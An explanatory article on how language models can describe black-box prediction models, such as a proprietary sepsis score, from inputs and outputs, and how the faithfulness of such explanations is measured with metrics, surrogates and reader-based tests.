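# Can language models explain a whole black-box model from its inputs and outputs?

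## What does it mean to explain a whole model from its inputs and outputs?

A black-box model is a predictive program whose users see its inputs and outputs but not the computation in between. The owner may keep that computation secret, or it may involve so many learned numbers that nobody can follow it. Explaining the whole model means describing, in terms a person can use, how its outputs depend on its inputs across all the inputs it handles. Statisticians and computer scientists have long used graphs and simpler models for this. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also write the description. They can work from examples of what the black box does, or run it on inputs they choose.

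Hospitals have a practical need for such descriptions. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records, according to ONC, the federal office for health information technology. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary program from the records company Epic Systems. Every 15 minutes, it scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the encounters above the threshold involved sepsis. These results help a hospital judge how far to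 trust an alert, but the study was not designed to show which facts about a patient raise the score, how steeply, or in what combinations.

Liu and Yang (2026) start from the same problem in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*. They write that clinicians and regulators want to know what a prediction model computes, where it is wrong and whether the unexpected patterns in it are real, but a commercial model often comes only as an interface that returns predictions. Inputs and outputs can establish only what the model computes. Judging whether an output is wrong or a pattern is real requires medical knowledge or a record of what happened to the patients.

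Developers' documentation fills part of the gap, but US hospitals will soon be able to count on less of it. A federal criterion from late 2023 required developers of certified health software to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, covering how it was built, validated and maintained, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that a final rule of October 2026 removes that requirement on 28 December.

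### Who explains what, and with what access

The *target model* is the model being explained, here the sepsis score. The *explainer* is the language model that writes the explanation without seeing the target's internals. The *reader* is the person, program or second language model that uses the explanation to predict the target's outputs.

An explainer with *fixed-sample access* receives a set of inputs and the target's outputs, such as a hospital's log of past patients and their sepsis scores, and cannot get more. An explainer with *query access* chooses the inputs, including patients who never existed, and sees the outputs. It can change only a patient's age and see whether the score changes, whereas a log may hold no two patients who differ in age alone. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, raised this distinction but set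 it aside because they found too little published work on it. They also asked whether the explainer knows every input the model uses. If the sepsis score depends on a laboratory value that the log omits, two identical-looking records can have different scores, and no description based on the recorded inputs can account for both.

A method that needs only inputs and outputs is *model-agnostic*, meaning it works on any kind of target. It treats the two Epic models the same way, even though they are built differently. The first was a logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of patient data. The second uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees.

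A *global explanation* describes how the target behaves over its whole range of inputs, and a *local explanation* accounts for one prediction or for behaviour close to one input. Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025), in *LLMs for Explainable AI*, give the example of a spam filter. A local explanation of why it blocked one message might cite the phrase "claim your prize". A global explanation would list the words and patterns, such as a high density of links, that influence the filter across all messages. The difference matters when harm is visible only across many decisions. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s. The application data did not mention ethnicity, yet the program lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities, whom it in effect identified by surname and place of birth. An explanation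 of one rejection could easily miss this bias, because it shows up only when applicants are compared.

Targets also differ in what they return. A *classification* model, or classifier, returns a class, such as "alert" or "no alert", and a *regression* model returns a number. The sepsis score is a number, which a hospital turns into a class by choosing a threshold. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a score of 25 would count as an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Each of the four health systems had also tuned the model on its own past patients, so there are strictly four target models, and an explanation of Michigan's may not hold for Emory's.

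Many risk models produce a probability *p*, which analysts often convert to *log-odds*, the logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. Log-odds are useful because separate effects can add up on this scale. Suppose a stroke model computes the log-odds of death as −6, plus 0.06 for each year of age, plus 0.8 if the patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Atrial fibrillation then raises the predicted probability from 14% to 27% at age 70, and from 35% to 55% at age 90. The effect seems to depend on age when measured in probabilities, but it is 0.8 in log-odds for every patient, so a short description can state it once.

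### The task in formal terms

Write *f* for the target model, so that *f*(*x*) is its output for the input *x*. The explainer obtains pairs (*x*₁, *f*(*x*₁)), (*x*₂, *f*(*x*₂)) and so on. Under query access it picks each *x* itself and can let the choice depend on what it has already seen. From the pairs it writes an explanation *e*, which may be a paragraph of prose, a list of rules or a formula. A reader then takes *e* together with a new input and states what output to expect. The reader equipped with *e* thus acts as a function too; call it *g*. *Faithfulness* is the closeness of *g* to *f*, and one can write the shortfall as

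error of *e* = average of *d*(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) over inputs *x* drawn from *D*.

Here *d* measures the gap between two outputs. For example, it could be 1 if two classes differ and 0 if they agree, or the squared difference between two numbers. *D* is a distribution of inputs, meaning which inputs occur and how often.

A faithfulness score means little unless we know *D*. Suppose the imaginary stroke model also subtracts 1 from the log-odds of every patient over 90. An explanation that omits this rule would score almost perfectly on a ward where one patient in a hundred is over 90, but poorly in a nursing home, where many more are.

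The result also depends on the reader. A reader given the sentence "risk rises with age, and atrial fibrillation adds to it" can tell that an 80-year-old with atrial fibrillation has a higher predicted risk than a 70-year-old without it, but cannot recover the figures of 14% and 27%. One reader will imagine a steep rise with age and another a gentle one, so they derive different functions *g* from the same *e*. If *e* is the formula itself, every competent reader derives the same *g*.

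*Evolving Explanations* (2026) builds this step into its definition of the task. The text must allow a reader to extract a mathematical expression, the expression must agree numerically with the original within a set tolerance, and the text must be as simple as possible. Symbolic regression, an automatic search for equations that fit data, has already produced the original formula, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. But the same conditions suit a black box. Simplicity is needed because, without some limit on length, an explainer could hand over its list of input-output pairs and score perfectly on them.

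Guidotti and colleagues gave an older definition that puts the steps in a different order. One first builds a comprehensible predictor that mimics the black box over its whole range, then derives the explanation from that predictor. A simpler model that imitates the target in this way, such as a formula or a rule list, is called a *surrogate*. A language model can build a surrogate before it describes anything. It can also write the text directly from the examples, in which case nothing imitates *f* until somebody reads the text.

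### Faithful, accurate, plausible

Faithfulness measures how closely *g* matches *f*, regardless of how accurate *f* is about the world. Guidotti and colleagues call this "fidelity" and note that it can be calculated in the same way as accuracy, with the black box's outputs in place of the true answers. A perfectly faithful explanation of a bad model therefore includes the model's errors. Liu and Yang make the same point about medicine, where a model may have learned noise from its training data that a faithful description will then include.

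The first Epic model shows why someone might still want such a description. Several outside studies found that it performed poorly, and Wong and colleagues suggest that one reason may be its use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors commonly give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises with antibiotics partly reflects a suspicion it was supposed to precede. A faithful explanation would have to mention antibiotics, and a doctor who read it could spot the problem. An explanation that cited only fever, a fast pulse and falling blood pressure would be a less accurate description of the model, even though it would sound more like good medicine.

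That second explanation has *plausibility*, meaning that it convinces readers. Language models are unusually good at producing plausible text, whether or not it is true. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, warn of false statements that seem correct until someone checks them carefully, and Bilal and colleagues give a similar warning about explanations. A language model trained on thousands of medical texts could write a credible account of a sepsis score without seeing a single example of the score's behaviour. The account might even be broadly right, because the target learned from patients and medical texts describe patients. A reader's approval is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. To test faithfulness, someone has to compare *g* with *f* on inputs that the explainer did not see.

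### The older tools

Several methods that predate language models can also work from inputs and outputs alone. To draw a *partial dependence plot* for age, an analyst sets every patient's age to 50, averages the target's outputs, repeats this at 51, 52 and so on, and plots the averages. The curve shows the average effect of age, so it can hide differences between patients. If the predicted risk rises with age in men and falls with age in women, the curve may be flat.

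*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) creates many slight variations on one input, runs the target on them and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The simple model's weights indicate which features mattered near that input. *SHAP* (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a rule from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings to divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the input features. Each feature receives a positive or negative contribution. Both methods explain single predictions, but analysts often average the size of SHAP contributions over a whole dataset and present the resulting ranking of features as a global explanation. This ranking does not explain the whole model in the sense set out above, because it does not determine *g*. For example, knowing that age matters most is not enough to predict the score at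 age 80.

A *global surrogate tree* determines *g*. The analyst runs the target on many inputs and trains a single decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, to predict the target's outputs instead of the true outcomes. Anyone can follow the branches to a prediction, though a tree that closely imitates a complicated target may be too large to understand as a whole.

An *additive model* computes its output as a sum of separate curves, one for each input, which a person can inspect one at a time. The explainable boosting machine is a modern version that also includes a limited number of terms for pairs of inputs. Liu and Yang included explainable boosting machines among their target models. They also had an analyst fit a largely additive surrogate to every target's log-odds, for comparison with the language model.

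### Three jobs for a language model

Work on language models in explainable AI covers three jobs, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. The simplest is rewording. Software runs SHAP or a similar method on a prediction, and the language model turns the resulting numbers into a paragraph for a doctor or a customer. Any errors in the numbers carry over into the paragraph, and the language model may add more. TalkToEBM, which Liu and Yang cite as earlier work, does something similar. It gives a language model the graphs of an explainable boosting machine, and the language model describes them and picks out surprising effects. The graphs already show how the boosting machine computes its output, so the language model is interpreting a transparent model rather than a black box.

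Language models can also answer questions about stored explanations. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) does this for an image classifier that sorts pictures of scenes into classes such as "bedroom". A separate method had already analysed the classifier picture by picture and recorded, as logical rules, which objects were sufficient for each decision. A global explanation that pools such rules can contain thousands of them, too many for anyone to read, so GLARE stores them in a database. When a user asks, for example, what percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall, a language model uses 24 templates to help convert the question into a database query, and a second small language model puts the result into words.

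In a test on 500 questions, one fine-tuned language model with 9 billion parameters wrote queries that returned the right result 95.2% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a program that only matched text patterns. This measures how well the questions were translated into queries. If the stored rules describe the classifier incorrectly, even a correctly translated question will retrieve an incorrect description. Vasu and Mangannavar limited the language model to translation because they regard language models that generate explanations directly as prone to inventing them.

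To explain a whole model from its inputs and outputs, a language model has to find the pattern in the target's behaviour as well as describe it, because no other method has analysed the target beforehand. In Liu and Yang's audit, the explainer wrote code that ran the target on any patients it specified, and it received the log-odds. It finished with a formula that a program could compare with the target on other patients. An explainer that receives a fixed list of examples and has to answer in prose has the same task but less information, and its answer leaves more for the reader to fill in.

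## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful?

The main test of faithfulness is whether a reader can predict the target model's outputs from the explanation. A tester sets some inputs aside before the explainer starts work. The reader later uses the explanation to predict the target's output for each one, and the tester compares these predictions with the actual outputs, including the target's mistakes. If a sepsis model raises a false alarm, for example, a faithful explanation should lead the reader to expect an alarm.

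### Scores and baselines

For a classifier, the usual score is *label agreement*, the share of inputs on which the explanation implies the same class as the target model. A poor explanation can still score high. If a sepsis model returns "no alert" for 90% of patients, the explanation "it never raises an alert" scores 90%. A tester therefore needs to know the score from always naming the most common class.

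For a target that returns numbers, the usual score is *R²*, the share of the variance in the outputs that the explanation reproduces:

R² = 1 − [sum of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / [sum of (*f*(*x*) − *m*)²]

As before, *f*(*x*) is the target's output and *g*(*x*) is the reader's prediction, while *m* is the mean of the target's outputs on the test inputs. A reader who always predicts *m* scores 0, and one whose predictions are all correct scores 1.

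Suppose the target gives four patients scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40. A reader who predicts 15, 20, 30 and 35 has an R² of 0.9. A reader who predicts 5, 10, 15 and 20 gets the order and proportions right but has an R² of −0.5, which is worse than predicting the mean every time. This is a serious problem for prose explanations, which often give the direction of an effect but not its size. Label agreement penalises different errors and has a different baseline, so a label agreement of 0.8 and an R² of 0.8 are not equally good results.

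Neither score shows how much of the reader's success came from the explanation. A doctor could predict many of a sepsis model's alerts without reading anything about the model. *Simulatability gain* corrects for this by subtracting the reader's accuracy without the explanation from their accuracy with it. If a reader predicts 70% of the target's outputs correctly without the explanation and 82% with it, the gain is 12 percentage points, which is 40% of the 30 points the reader could have gained.

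Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use this second figure as their main measure and call it normalised simulatability gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

With the figures above, this is (0.82 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.4. A negative value means the explanation misled the reader. The measure is unstable when the reader already does very well. Going from 97% to 98.5% counts as half the possible gain, although the reader may have corrected only a few answers.

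In their study, the target language model is also the explainer, and each explanation covers one of its decisions. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second language model then predicts the first model's decision about another patient, who differs from the first in at most two features. Across 18 target models and seven datasets, explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible gain.

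Even a perfect explanation could not have reached 100%, because some of the targets gave different answers when asked the same question again. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a reader who always knew the most likely answer of one target, Qwen3-32B, would have achieved 77.8% of the possible gain, compared with 35.6% for the explanations. Gradient-boosted trees and most other conventional prediction models always return the same output for the same input, so this limit does not apply to them.

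Some explanations also failed badly in ways the averages don't show. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the target, all five language models serving as readers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

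### Rebuilding the target with nothing fitted

A resourceful reader can fill gaps in a poor explanation, and a careless one can waste a good explanation. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, avoid both problems by replacing the reader with a fixed calculation. They start from explanations that provide one curve per feature, such as partial dependence plots. To predict the target's output for a new input, they read each curve at that input's value and add up the readings:

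*g*(*x*) = *a* + *c*₁(*x*₁) + *c*₂(*x*₂) + … + *c*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

Here *c*₁ is the curve for the first feature, shifted so that its average is zero, and the other curves are shifted the same way. The constant *a*, the only fitted value, makes the average prediction equal the target's average output. An analyst could instead train a flexible program to predict the target from the curve readings, but the program might learn patterns that the curves do not contain, and its score would then partly reflect its own ability.

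SHAP and LIME need an extra step because they explain one prediction at a time. For each feature, Selbæk and Hammer plot its contributions to many predictions against the feature's value, average them within 20 bins and join the averages into a curve. They warn against a simpler method for SHAP, which is to add up the contributions for each similar patient and average the totals to predict a new patient's score. Each total always equals the target's output minus its average output, so invented contributions with the same totals would predict just as well, and the test would not measure whether the explanation is faithful.

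Selbæk and Hammer applied the construction to 13 real datasets, with four types of target model. On unseen data, the SHAP curves had an average R² of 0.80 against the target's outputs, compared with 0.71 for accumulated local effects (ALE), 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. ALE builds its curves by making small changes to a feature, only in records that already have nearby values.

They then shuffled the values along each curve, so that a rise of 10 points at age 80, for example, might appear at age 40 instead. Every method's score fell below zero, to −0.42 for SHAP and −0.65 for partial dependence. The score therefore depends on what the explanation contains.

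Comparing predictions with true outcomes was less informative. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the SHAP curves scored 0.895 and the LIME curves 0.845. A linear model that Selbæk and Hammer fitted to the raw data, without using any explanation, scored 0.883. A predictor can do well on this comparison with information about the task but none about the target model.

### The best additive summary

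An R² of 0.7 might mean that the curves are poor, or that the target combines its inputs in ways that no set of separate curves could describe. Selbæk and Hammer prove a theorem that distinguishes these cases when the features are independent, meaning that the values of some features give no information about the values of the others. The sum of the partial dependence curves then approximates the target with the smallest average squared error that any sum of one curve per feature can achieve, whatever the curves' shapes.

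The proof begins with a partial dependence curve. The curve's height at age 70, for example, is the target's average output after an analyst sets every patient's age to 70. If age is independent of the other features, real 70-year-olds have the same mix of those features as all patients, so the height is also the target's average output for real 70-year-olds.

One can then split the target into a constant, the centred partial dependence curves and a remainder, which contains the interactions between features. The remainder averages zero among patients aged 70, among patients aged 71, and so on for every value of every single feature. This makes it uncorrelated with any curve that depends on one feature, so no additive summary can capture any of it. For any additive summary,

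average squared error = average squared gap from the partial dependence sum + variance of the interactions

Changing the curves affects only the first term, and the partial dependence curves make it zero. The remaining variance comes from interactions between features, which an additive explanation can't describe. If interactions account for 30% of the target's variance, an additive explanation can reach an R² of at most 0.70, so one with an R² of 0.69 is close to the best possible. A much better explanation would have to describe the interactions. The same limit applies to prose that lists each feature's effect separately.

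The theorem fails when features depend on one another. An imaginary model takes two blood-pressure readings, measures how far each is above or below average, and multiplies the two results. Both partial dependence curves are flat, because the analyst pairs each value of one reading with everybody's value of the other, and the positive and negative products cancel. If the readings were independent, a flat line would be the best additive summary.

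But the two readings usually rise and fall together. If they were almost always equally far from average, their product would be close to the square of either one, and a single U-shaped curve would reproduce the model almost perfectly. The partial dependence curves would still be flat, because they average over pairs of readings that rarely occur in real patients.

Selbæk and Hammer used artificial data to measure how much this matters, multiplying each partial dependence curve by a fitted number. When features are independent, the theorem implies that this rescaling cannot help, and it changed R² by no more than 0.4% for three of the four types of target. When they set the correlation between features to 0.85, rescaling raised R² by 59% for neural networks but by only 4% for random forests, which average many decision trees. They suggest, but did not test, that neural networks return more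 extreme outputs for unrealistic combinations of inputs.

Dependence between features also changed which method did best. SHAP scored slightly below partial dependence on the artificial datasets with independent features, and 0.096 above it on the real ones. The partial dependence sum is not an upper limit on real data, where another method's curves scored higher in 48% of comparisons. Medical records contain many related measurements, so matching the partial dependence score does not show that an additive explanation of a hospital model has reached its limit.

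### Six metrics and a damaged explanation

Researchers have also proposed many metrics that judge an explanation without rebuilding the target. Selbæk and Hammer tested five of them alongside their own. They used each metric to score an intact explanation and a damaged copy, then recorded how often the intact one scored better, which would happen half the time by chance. They damaged the copies either by shuffling each curve's values or by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's own.

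| Metric | What it measures | Right with the mildest noise | Right with shuffled values | Average over all four kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether contributions match the change in output when groups of features are set to their averages | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| R² of the rebuilt predictor | Whether the summed curves reproduce the target's outputs | 93% | 100% | 97% |
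| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | Whether contributions match the output's response to small random changes in the input | 76% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness | How unequally the explanation divides importance among features | 37% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | How widely the explanation spreads importance across features | 34% | 28% | 32% |

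Selbæk and Hammer do not claim that their metric is the best, and the difference between it and faithfulness correlation is too small to rank them. The metrics sparseness and complexity usually favoured the damaged explanation. Both favour explanations that concentrate on a few features, and noise can create such concentration by exaggerating one feature. Infidelity handled noise fairly well but usually favoured shuffled curves over intact ones. Shuffling keeps the size of each effect, and Selbæk and Hammer argue that infidelity mostly responds to size.

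Max-sensitivity did well, but it never compares the explanation with the target. It probably detected the damage because noisy and shuffled curves jump up and down. If so, it would miss a smooth curve that was wrong. Selbæk and Hammer also note that they damaged curves, while some metrics work on contributions derived from those curves, so another kind of damage might produce a different ranking.

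All of this applies to explanations that a program can turn into numbers, including a formula written by a language model. A prose explanation has no curves to add up, so testing it requires a reader who understands language.

### When the reader is a language model

Studies with human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the reader. But this model may answer from its own knowledge of the task and largely ignore the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) investigated this problem with text classifiers, such as ones that sort film reviews into positive and negative or short biographies by profession.

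In the simplest condition, the reader received only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Other conditions added an explanation, 20 texts labeled by the target, or both. Some explanations listed words for the concepts that the target used, some gave a weight to each word in a text, and some were short written justifications from another language model. The reader then predicted the target's labels for 20 new texts. The researchers chose texts so that the target was wrong on about half of them. A reader that ignored the target and always gave the correct class would therefore score about 50%.

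Three of the four readers scored roughly 64% to 68% on average, whatever information they received. Concept-based explanations generally added only one to three points, and the written justifications did not reliably help any of these readers. The fourth reader, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower on average with every kind of explanation. Readers also tended to give the same answers in every condition. Answers in any two conditions matched 77% to 90% of the time, averaged over readers and datasets.

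The results on film reviews show that the readers were judging the sentiment themselves instead of predicting the target's output. Given only the task and the class names, every reader matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time. Across all conditions, the readers agreed with the target only 45% to 53% of the time, about what a reader would score by classifying the reviews correctly and ignoring the target. Explicitly telling readers to reproduce the target's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

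Another comparison used biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described the "dentist" class with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". A second method gave "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the class. Readers averaged 71.2% with each method.

A small gain does not prove that the reader ignored the explanation, because the explanation may have contained little useful information. Poché and colleagues say that their results fit a shortcut but "do not establish that explanations are unused". Gains were clearest on a dataset of emotions, where the reader had to separate classes as close as anger and annoyance and could not rely as much on its own judgement. The readers were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might follow an explanation more carefully, though they would also have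 more prior knowledge of the task. Mayne and colleagues measured gains of up to 10.8 points with a different set of readers, which shows that language models can make some use of explanations.

Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the target's errors in the test, because that is where knowing the target differs most from knowing the task. They also recommend using several readers and unfamiliar or difficult tasks. For a sepsis score, a tester could include many patients whose scores would surprise a doctor.

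### When the explainer already knows the subject

The explainer can take a similar shortcut by relying on prior knowledge of the subject instead of learning from the examples. Testing its explanation on new patients may not expose this, because a textbook description of sepsis will predict part of the target's behaviour. Doing well on the test would therefore not show that the explainer can learn anything from inputs and outputs. An auditor most needs to know about behaviour that no textbook would suggest, such as a risk score that rises when a doctor prescribes antibiotics.

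The easiest control is to prompt the explainer to describe the target model from only its input names and purpose, before providing any of the target's outputs. The tester scores this description in the usual way. If the explainer's final description scores no better, the input-output examples did not measurably improve it.

A tester can also *rename the inputs*, replacing "age" and "pulse" with "x1" and "x2", so the explainer cannot tell what they mean. Poché and colleagues show how easily renaming can fail. They replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", then gave the reader an "explanation" that merely linked each label to its original name, for example "surgeon". Although it contained no information about how the target made its decisions, it scored 2.2 points above the best genuine method and 13.8 points above no explanation, because the reader could once again classify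 the texts on its own.

The values of a numerical input can also reveal what it represents, even after it is renamed. For example, a column of whole numbers between 18 and 100 still looks like age. Renaming also prevents the explainer from using knowledge that would help it choose sensible queries for the target, so a low score with renamed inputs may underestimate how well the explainer would do in practice.

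*Swapped explanations* test whether an explanation is specific to the model it describes. Suppose two hospitals have different stroke models. If a reader predicts the second hospital's model equally well from an explanation of the first, the explanation has probably captured only what the two models share. Mayne and colleagues tried a similar swap with single decisions, replacing a model's explanation of its own answer with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points across the five families.

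They interpret the drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap, which matters more for an outside explainer. The substitute explanations may have worked because they stated common knowledge about heart disease or income. Or the two language models may have used similar criteria, in which case an explanation of one was a fair description of the other. The swap cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

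*Randomised targets* can show whether an explainer relies on the examples or on prior knowledge of the subject, because they break the link between the subject and the target's behaviour. An experimenter might shuffle the outcomes before training the target, or reverse some of its effects so that a fast pulse lowers the sepsis score. An explainer that relies on the examples should report the strange behaviour, whereas one that recites prior knowledge will give the usual medical account and score badly. Planting a single known flaw in an otherwise realistic model is a milder version of this test.

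The same control can check language models that only put existing evidence into words. *DISSOLVR* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) predicts how well chemicals dissolve using gradient-boosted trees, then has a language model turn evidence such as the trees' decision paths into a chemical explanation. The software hides the predicted solubility until the language model has analysed the evidence, so the model can't work backwards from the answer. But the model might draw on general chemistry and describe what usually makes a molecule soluble instead of what these trees did. If its explanation still followed conventional chemistry when the trees were trained on randomised solubilities, the explanation could not have come from the evidence. Passing this test would show only that the language model reports the evidence it receives, not that it could find the pattern from inputs and outputs.

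### What ratings by language models measure

A much easier procedure is to ask a language model how faithful an explanation is. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) studied such ratings on a large scale. GPT-5.4 rated explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots. It scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, usefulness for action and faithfulness. It received the explanation, a description of the task and dataset, the type of target model and the name of the explanation method. For explanations of single predictions, it also received the prediction and some of the input values. GPT-5.4 did not run the target on other inputs, so it could not check whether the explanation predicted the target's behaviour.

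Differences between the five methods accounted for an estimated 87% of the variance in the faithfulness ratings. Some methods may well be more faithful than others, but GPT-5.4 could have produced the same pattern by rating each method on its reputation.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with a behavioural measure. The measure removes features from an input, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and records how much the target's output changes. If the ranking is right, removing the top features should change the output a lot. The correlation between the ratings and this measure was −0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The ratings therefore gave almost no indication of how an explanation would perform on the measure, although this is only one behavioural measure and it tests only whether the ranking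 is right.

The ratings correlated much more strongly, at 0.66 to 0.75, with measures of *stability*, meaning that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect a difference between the two methods, since SHAP was generally more stable than LIME and also received higher ratings. A stable explanation can also be wrong. For example, an explainer could repeat "the score depends only on age" for every patient even if the score also depends on other factors.

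People's ratings agreed better with those of GPT-5.4. Forty-eight participants rated explanations from a single case about customers leaving a telephone company. Across 32 combinations of explanation and quality, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with GPT-5.4's. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present their system as a way to screen explanations for perceived quality before studies with people, and the correlation partly supports that use. It cannot show that the ratings track faithfulness, because the participants, like GPT-5.4, did not test the explanations against the target's behaviour.

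## Do language models explain better from given examples or from queries of their own?

*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) compared how well language models described the same hidden rules when they were given a fixed set of examples and when they could choose inputs to query. The models usually described the rules better when they could choose. However, their chosen inputs were not always more informative than random ones, and part of the benefit seems to have come from making a guess and then checking it. This study and the others below used language models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher.

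### A rule from ten examples

Fixed examples must be written as text before a language model can explain a classifier from them. In *MaNtLE*, Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) wrote each row of a table as a string of short statements, such as "a equal to yes. b equal to 2. lbl equal to True.", where "a" and "b" are input features and "lbl" is the classifier's prediction. The word "explanation:" follows the last row, and the language model continues with a sentence about the classifier, such as "If fruit color is red, then apple".

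The language model was T5-Large, an early Google model that could read only 10 to 12 examples at once. Menon and colleagues trained it for the task on about 200,000 artificial datasets. A program generated each dataset from a known rule, so the correct explanation was always available. Some rules had a single condition. Others joined conditions with "and" or "or", negated a condition, or included a word such as "seldom". Many features had meaningless names like "hxva", which kept T5 from relying on prior knowledge.

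The trained T5 model still tended to oversimplify. One artificial rule assigned the label "tupa" when "aehw" was "no" and "hxva" was "africas". T5 mentioned only the second condition and said the label "definitely" applied when it was met. It seldom combined conditions, and it never wrote a rule for when a label does *not* apply.

Menon and colleagues then tried it on real data. They trained four types of classifier, including neural networks and gradient-boosted trees, on each of three datasets. The classifiers predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a convict will reoffend and whether a traveller will buy insurance. T5 received ten examples at a time. A program served as the reader, applying each resulting rule to the data.

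The best version of MaNtLE generates a candidate rule for each feature and keeps the one that agrees most often with the ten examples. Across the 12 classifiers, the chosen rules matched an average of 72% of the predictions in those examples. LIME matched 53%, and Anchors, which looks for if-then rules that hold reliably around a given input, matched 65%. Each method could run the classifier at most 15 times, which hurt LIME in particular because it typically uses 5,000 variations of an input.

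Menon and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it covers only examples the explainer had already seen. On new examples, MaNtLE's rules matched 55% of predictions, compared with 60% for Anchors, 51% for LIME and about 50% expected from a coin toss.

The way MaNtLE chooses its rule explains much of the drop from seen to new examples. T5's first answer matched 56% of the examples it had seen and 53% of new ones. Choosing the candidate that best fitted the seen examples added 17 percentage points on those examples but only 2 on new ones. With ten examples, some wrong rules will fit well by luck, and this method will often choose one of them. Scores rose on both seen and new data when Menon and colleagues generated rules from eight groups of ten examples and chose the rule that best fitted all 80.

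In a study with 23 participants, reading MaNtLE's explanations still improved predictions of the income classifiers' behaviour in 46% of cases and worsened them in 19%. LIME's explanations improved predictions in 15% of cases and worsened them in 38%, even though LIME had its full budget this time. Anchors' explanations improved predictions in 19% of cases and worsened them in 31%.

### Describing how two models differ

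Later language models can read far more than ten rows and need no special training for the task. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) gave four of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, roughly 150 rows at once as JSON text. Each row contained the inputs and the predictions of two classifiers trained for the same task. The researchers named the features and explained the classes in the prompt, then asked where the two classifiers disagreed and over what ranges of values.

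The targets were pairs of logistic regressions, decision trees or small neural networks, trained on data about blood donors, diabetes or cars. The classifiers in a pair were within 5 percentage points of each other in accuracy but gave different predictions for 15% to 30% of inputs. Doda and colleagues created most of these differences by adding random noise to a classifier's weights or thresholds, so a language model could not have worked them out from general knowledge.

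In the test, another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the description of the differences, along with new inputs and the first classifier's predictions for them. It then predicted the second classifier's outputs.

Some of the best results came from Gemini's descriptions of decision trees for blood donors. The reader predicted the second tree correctly 70% of the time when the two trees disagreed and 83% of the time when they agreed, for an overall accuracy of about 80%. But the trees agreed on 75% to 80% of donors, so a reader could have scored almost as well by ignoring the description and copying the first tree's predictions.

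But copying would have failed on every disagreement, so the reader did learn something about where the trees differ. If the trees disagreed about 225 of 1,000 donors, a reader with these rates would correctly predict 158 of the disagreements and wrongly predict 132 others. On the car data, which has four classes instead of two, the corresponding accuracies for decision trees fell to 58% and 71%.

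Doda and colleagues also tried showing the language models the decision trees' internal rules, so the trees were no longer black boxes. With GPT-4o as explainer, the reader's accuracy on the blood donor data rose to 73% where the trees disagreed and 92% where they agreed. GPT-4o could describe the trees well when it was given the rules, and the reader could apply the descriptions, which suggests that the hard part was recovering the rules from 150 rows. Showing the weights of logistic regressions and neural networks helped much less, typically by 3% to 5% at most.

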